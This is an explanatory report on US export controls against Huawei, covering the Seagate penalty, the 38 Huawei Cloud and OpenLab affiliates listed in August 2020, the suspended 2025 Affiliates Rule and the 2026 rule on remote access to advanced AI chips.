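The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) reports that Seagate supplied Huawei with about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion between August 17, 2020 and September 29, 2021, in 429 violations. The only two other companies able to make such drives had publicly stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate became Huawei's sole supplier of them, extended it more than $1 billion in credit, and signed an agreement in March 2021 for over five million drives.

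Seagate admitted the conduct as part of the settlement. The $300 million penalty was the largest standalone administrative penalty in BIS's history and more than twice the agency's estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales. BIS also required several years of audits and issued an order denying Seagate export privileges, which it suspended for five years.

The case is good evidence that the August rule worked on most of the market. Two of the three suppliers stopped selling to Huawei at once, although their products were not chips and Huawei had no part in designing them. But the third was able to keep Huawei supplied with hard drives by itself for over a year, and the penalty came 19 months after its last shipment.

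### Huawei's later chip supply

The rule worked faster against HiSilicon's processors. Huawei said in August 2020 that production of its high-end Kirin chips would end on September 15, the day after the shipping deadline.

A later case showed the limits of the August 2020 rule. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) cites an October 2024 Reuters report about a TSMC chip in a Huawei product. Press reports said Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered the chip. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. If the reports were correct, the rule covered the chip's final delivery to Huawei, but whether TSMC itself had needed a license would depend on what it knew, or had reason to know, about its customer's plans. The design and order a foundry receives do not necessarily show whose product the chip will end up in.

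The other development was production in China. In April 2024, Fortune's *Huawei reportedly keeps getting advanced chips* reported that Huawei was still obtaining advanced chips despite the controls, and its Pura 70 phone used a homegrown processor, reportedly made by SMIC. Footnote 1 also applies to Chinese plants. If SMIC makes a chip for Huawei with equipment derived from the listed American technology, SMIC needs a US license to deliver the chip, just as TSMC does.

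The rule is harder to enforce against a Chinese company, which makes it important to control the machines SMIC can buy. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in 2020, but the House committee complained that the strictest terms applied only to tools "uniquely capable" of making chips at 10 nanometers and below. A manufacturer could therefore hope to obtain equipment that also had less advanced uses. In the five months when BIS granted the 113 Huawei licenses, it also approved 188 for SMIC, about 90% of the applications, covering more than $41 billion of goods.

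## August 2020 to December 2026: 38 more affiliates, Huawei Cloud and the units still unnamed

On August 17, 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the rule on foreign-made chips and added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List. Most were units of Huawei Cloud, which rents out computing power and storage over the internet. BIS was still listing affiliates individually, so other Huawei companies remained off the list. In 2025 BIS introduced an ownership test to cover them, then suspended the test six weeks later.

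### The 38 affiliates

| Type of unit | Mainland China | Hong Kong | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Cloud | 8 | 1 | 13 | 22 |
| OpenLab | 1 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 1 | 28 | 38 |

BIS placed the 38 affiliates in 21 destinations. It counted Hong Kong as part of China, following a July 2020 executive order, although it had counted the two separately in May 2019.

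The 13 Huawei Cloud units outside China are in Latin America, Europe, Southeast Asia and South Africa. OpenLabs are centers where Huawei and outside companies develop, test and demonstrate products together. The 12 on the list include labs in Munich, Delhi, Dubai and Johannesburg. The other four affiliates are Toga Networks (Huawei's research company in Israel), Huawei Technologies Dusseldorf, Huawei Technologies R&D UK and Huawei Technologies Morocco.

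BIS justified the 38 listings by the risk of evasion, much as it had the earlier ones. It gave no separate reason for choosing cloud units, and the Commerce Department's announcement focused on chips. The choice makes sense, since a cloud business buys a lot of servers and an unlisted one would have been a convenient place to send hardware that Huawei's listed companies could not get.

The list was also uneven across countries. BIS had not previously listed any Huawei company in Israel, Morocco, Peru, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates. It now listed only the cloud unit in Peru, and only an OpenLab in both Turkey and the Emirates. A supplier to Huawei's sales company in Istanbul therefore had to work out whether that company was legally separate from the lab. If it was, the lab's listing did not extend to it.

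### Screening for a name and a city

The entry for Huawei Cloud Argentina gives its address as "Buenos Aires, Argentina", with no street or building. The name could refer to a company, a branch or simply Huawei's service there, whereas "Huawei Technologies Dusseldorf GmbH" is clearly a registered company.

This matters to a supplier whose software compares customers' names and addresses with the list. In its general answers to exporters, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats a near match as a red flag that the supplier must investigate, and suggests comparing corporate officers, business activities and contact details. The restrictions apply to a listed party wherever it operates, so a different street address does not clear a customer.

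Suppose the supplier receives an order from "HWC Servicios", a made-up company in Buenos Aires that sells cloud storage. The name does not obviously match a listed one. BIS treats sharing an address with a listed party as a red flag, but the supplier cannot check for this if the list gives only a city. It would have to find out who owns and runs HWC Servicios.

BIS revised a Huawei Cloud entry in February 2022, and its *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List; Correction* (2022) fixed three errors in that month's revisions to the list.

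### What listing a cloud unit restricts

The 38 entries carry the same terms as Huawei's other entries, including footnote 1. For a cloud unit, the license requirement therefore covers servers, chips, network equipment, software and technical data that are subject to the EAR, including many foreign-made items.

Suppose a factory in South Korea sells memory modules to Huawei Cloud Chile. The factory's machines meet the criteria in footnote 1, but the modules are not subject to the EAR for any other reason. On August 16, 2020, the factory needs no license if the Chilean unit is a separate company buying for itself. From August 17 it needs one, because the unit now has an entry with footnote 1. The factory can still deliver modules without a license until September 14, but only if they were already in production.

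The listings probably mattered more abroad than in mainland China. If Huawei Cloud Shenzhen is a division of a listed Chinese company, the restrictions already applied to it. But according to BIS's later account, they did not automatically extend to a listed company's branches in other countries. An entry for the cloud unit in Thailand or Argentina therefore removed doubt about whether the restrictions applied there.

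The harm the listings did to Huawei Cloud is hard to separate from the effect of the wider chip rule. Both took effect on the same day, and the chip rule also covered chips that Huawei's other listed companies bought for the cloud business. BIS then licensed some cloud computing items for Huawei before it stopped granting the company licenses, which makes the listings' effect even harder to measure.

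### Customers of Huawei Cloud

The listing does not in itself prohibit anyone from using Huawei Cloud. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance, companies can still buy from Huawei and pay it, and Baker McKenzie reported that the agency confirmed in September 2019 that services are generally not subject to the EAR. None of this guidance specifically addresses cloud customers, but it strongly suggests that a Chilean retailer, for example, can store its sales records with Huawei Cloud without a license.

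The license requirement does apply, however, if the customer gives Huawei something that is subject to the EAR. In the same 2019 guidance, BIS warned that the telecommunications industry sometimes calls a transfer of software or technology a "service", and that such a transfer to Huawei needs a license. An American software company that gives Huawei Cloud a copy of its program to install for customers could be making such a transfer. BIS also considers any transaction with a listed party a red flag, even when it is legal.

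Another risk comes from the chips in Huawei's data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns in *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, may violate US export controls. General Prohibition 10 forbids dealing in an item when one knows it was involved in an export violation, and BIS believes companies probably developed or produced these chips in violation of its rules. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) points out that BIS addressed the warning to people and companies in the United States and abroad.

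"Using" is a broad word, and it may cover training an AI model on rented Ascend chips, even though the customer never takes possession of them. This risk exists whether or not BIS has listed the particular cloud unit.

### Businesses that Huawei sold

An Entity List entry names a specific company, so it does not lapse when that company is sold. Huawei Marine Networks, the undersea cable business, had been listed by name since August 2019, and selling it did not remove the restrictions. A listed company can apply for removal, but it stays restricted until BIS publishes the change.

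Huawei also sold Honor, one of its phone brands, and its x86 server business, which made servers with Intel-type processors. Neither had its own entry when BIS added the 38 Huawei affiliates to the list. The restrictions applied to them while they were part of a listed Huawei company, but ended once they belonged to separate companies under other owners. A supplier would then need an Entity List license only if BIS listed the new company or if a listed party such as Huawei was involved in the supplier's transaction with it.

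This is reasonable if the sale is genuine, because Huawei gains nothing from the business and its listing doesn't benefit the buyer. But suppliers must judge whether Huawei still has a role, which is difficult.

### Advanced chips for unlisted affiliates

Whether BIS has named an affiliate no longer matters much for the most powerful AI chips. Since November 17, 2023, suppliers have needed a license to send these chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. They therefore need one to supply a Huawei subsidiary in Peru even if it is unlisted.

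In January 2025 the Biden administration moved much of the requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new system, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*). BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that it did.

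But this rule covers only advanced computing items. An unlisted Huawei subsidiary could still buy ordinary servers, test equipment or network parts under the usual rules for its country.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap on September 29, 2025, with its Affiliates Rule. The rule extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties. The listed owners' shares are added together, and the company faces the strictest terms that apply to any of them.

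Suppose Huawei Technologies owns 35% of a data center builder in Malaysia, and another Chinese company on the Entity List, which faces milder restrictions, owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so the rule covers the builder. It faces the same restrictions as Huawei, including the presumption of denial and footnote 1. The result would be the same if the two stakes were swapped.

Suppose the Malaysian builder owns 50% of a maintenance company in Thailand. The rule covers that company too, because it treats the builder like a listed owner. BIS does not multiply the shares down the chain, so the Thai company is covered even though the two listed companies' economic interest in it is only 50% × 50% = 25%.

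If the second company held 14% of the builder instead of 15%, the total would be 49% and the rule would not apply automatically. BIS would still treat a significant minority stake, or other close ties such as overlapping boards, as a red flag. A supplier who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but cannot find out how much, must resolve the question, get a license or find an applicable exception before shipping.

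The rule applies only down the ownership chain. It would cover a new Huawei subsidiary, but not a sister company with an unlisted parent. A business that Huawei sells would also fall outside the rule once listed parties owned less than half of it, unless BIS had listed the business by name.

### Arguments over the ownership test

BIS's main argument was that naming affiliates one by one left it having to keep finding and adding new companies. The Huawei listings illustrate this well, since even after three rounds BIS had left out companies in countries where Huawei plainly did business.

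The Treasury already applied a 50% test to companies under its financial sanctions. BIS argued that exporters who followed the Treasury's rule would find the new one easier to adopt. This is only partly convincing, because even a company with the right software and staff still has to research the ownership of customers linked to a different set of listed parties.

BIS acknowledged that this would take more time and money than checking names, especially when a listed company is privately held and little ownership information is public. It also acknowledged that the government's Consolidated Screening List, a combined search tool for restricted parties, would no longer include every company under Entity List restrictions. *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that BIS told exporters to check ownership separately. A supplier that misjudged a company's ownership could be liable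 even if it had not meant to break the rules.

An ownership test can also restrict too many companies or too few. It covers harmless subsidiaries without any specific finding about them, although they can ask for an exclusion. A listed party that cuts its stake in a company to 49% takes that company outside the test but may keep effective control of it. BIS asked the public whether the threshold should be lower, which would cover more of these companies but also force suppliers to investigate more small shareholdings.

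BIS expected the Entity List changes to produce 170 additional license applications a year, plus five from extending the foreign direct product rules. Those figures look low for a test covering the majority-owned foreign subsidiaries of every company on the list. Many suppliers might stop selling to these subsidiaries rather than apply for licenses, in which case the number of applications would be a poor measure of the rule's effect.

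### The suspension

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from November 10, 2025, after the United States and China agreed to a trade truce. The rule had been in effect for six weeks, during which a temporary general license allowed some transactions with newly covered affiliates.

The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to January 10, 2027. It did so without considering the public comments on the rule, so the extension does not show that the bureau has accepted the objections. It said it would consider the comments in later rulemaking. Unless the bureau acts again, the ownership test will return when the suspension ends.

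For now, suppliers are back to the legally distinct standard, so separate Huawei subsidiaries that aren't on the Entity List can buy many ordinary items for themselves.

### Remote access to chips abroad

Both the Entity List and the 2023 chip rule mainly restrict where hardware goes. A Chinese company could avoid them by renting time on American chips in someone else's data center. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing cloud computing power was not subject to the EAR and reaffirmed this in 2014.

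In May 2025 BIS warned that suppliers might need a license if they knew a data center would use their chips to train AI models for Chinese companies, but only if the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, goes much further. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if they know the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or the other countries concerned. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

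The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers that share work over a network count together. An operator that rented 500 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Singapore to a Chinese company would be below the threshold at each site, but above it if the two sites shared work.

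The rule also applies when a data center that bought its chips for other customers later starts serving Chinese ones. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. It also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from that requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

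The main change for Huawei is in what it can rent. Sending advanced chips to Huawei Cloud already required a license, whether or not BIS had listed the unit. But Huawei could rent 1,000 H100s from an independent data center in Malaysia and get the computing power without receiving any chips. The data center's supplier now needs a license if it knows of the arrangement, even if the customer is an unlisted Huawei subsidiary.

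The new rule does not stop Huawei from renting smaller amounts of computing power, and it does not restrict ordinary cloud services running on less advanced hardware. Case-by-case review is also more lenient than the presumption of denial that Huawei faces when it buys the chips itself.

Data centers that were already providing Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about whether those earlier arrangements were legal can be contested. Operators can point to the agency's opinions from 2009 and 2014, which make it hard to treat every past rental to a Chinese company as evasion.
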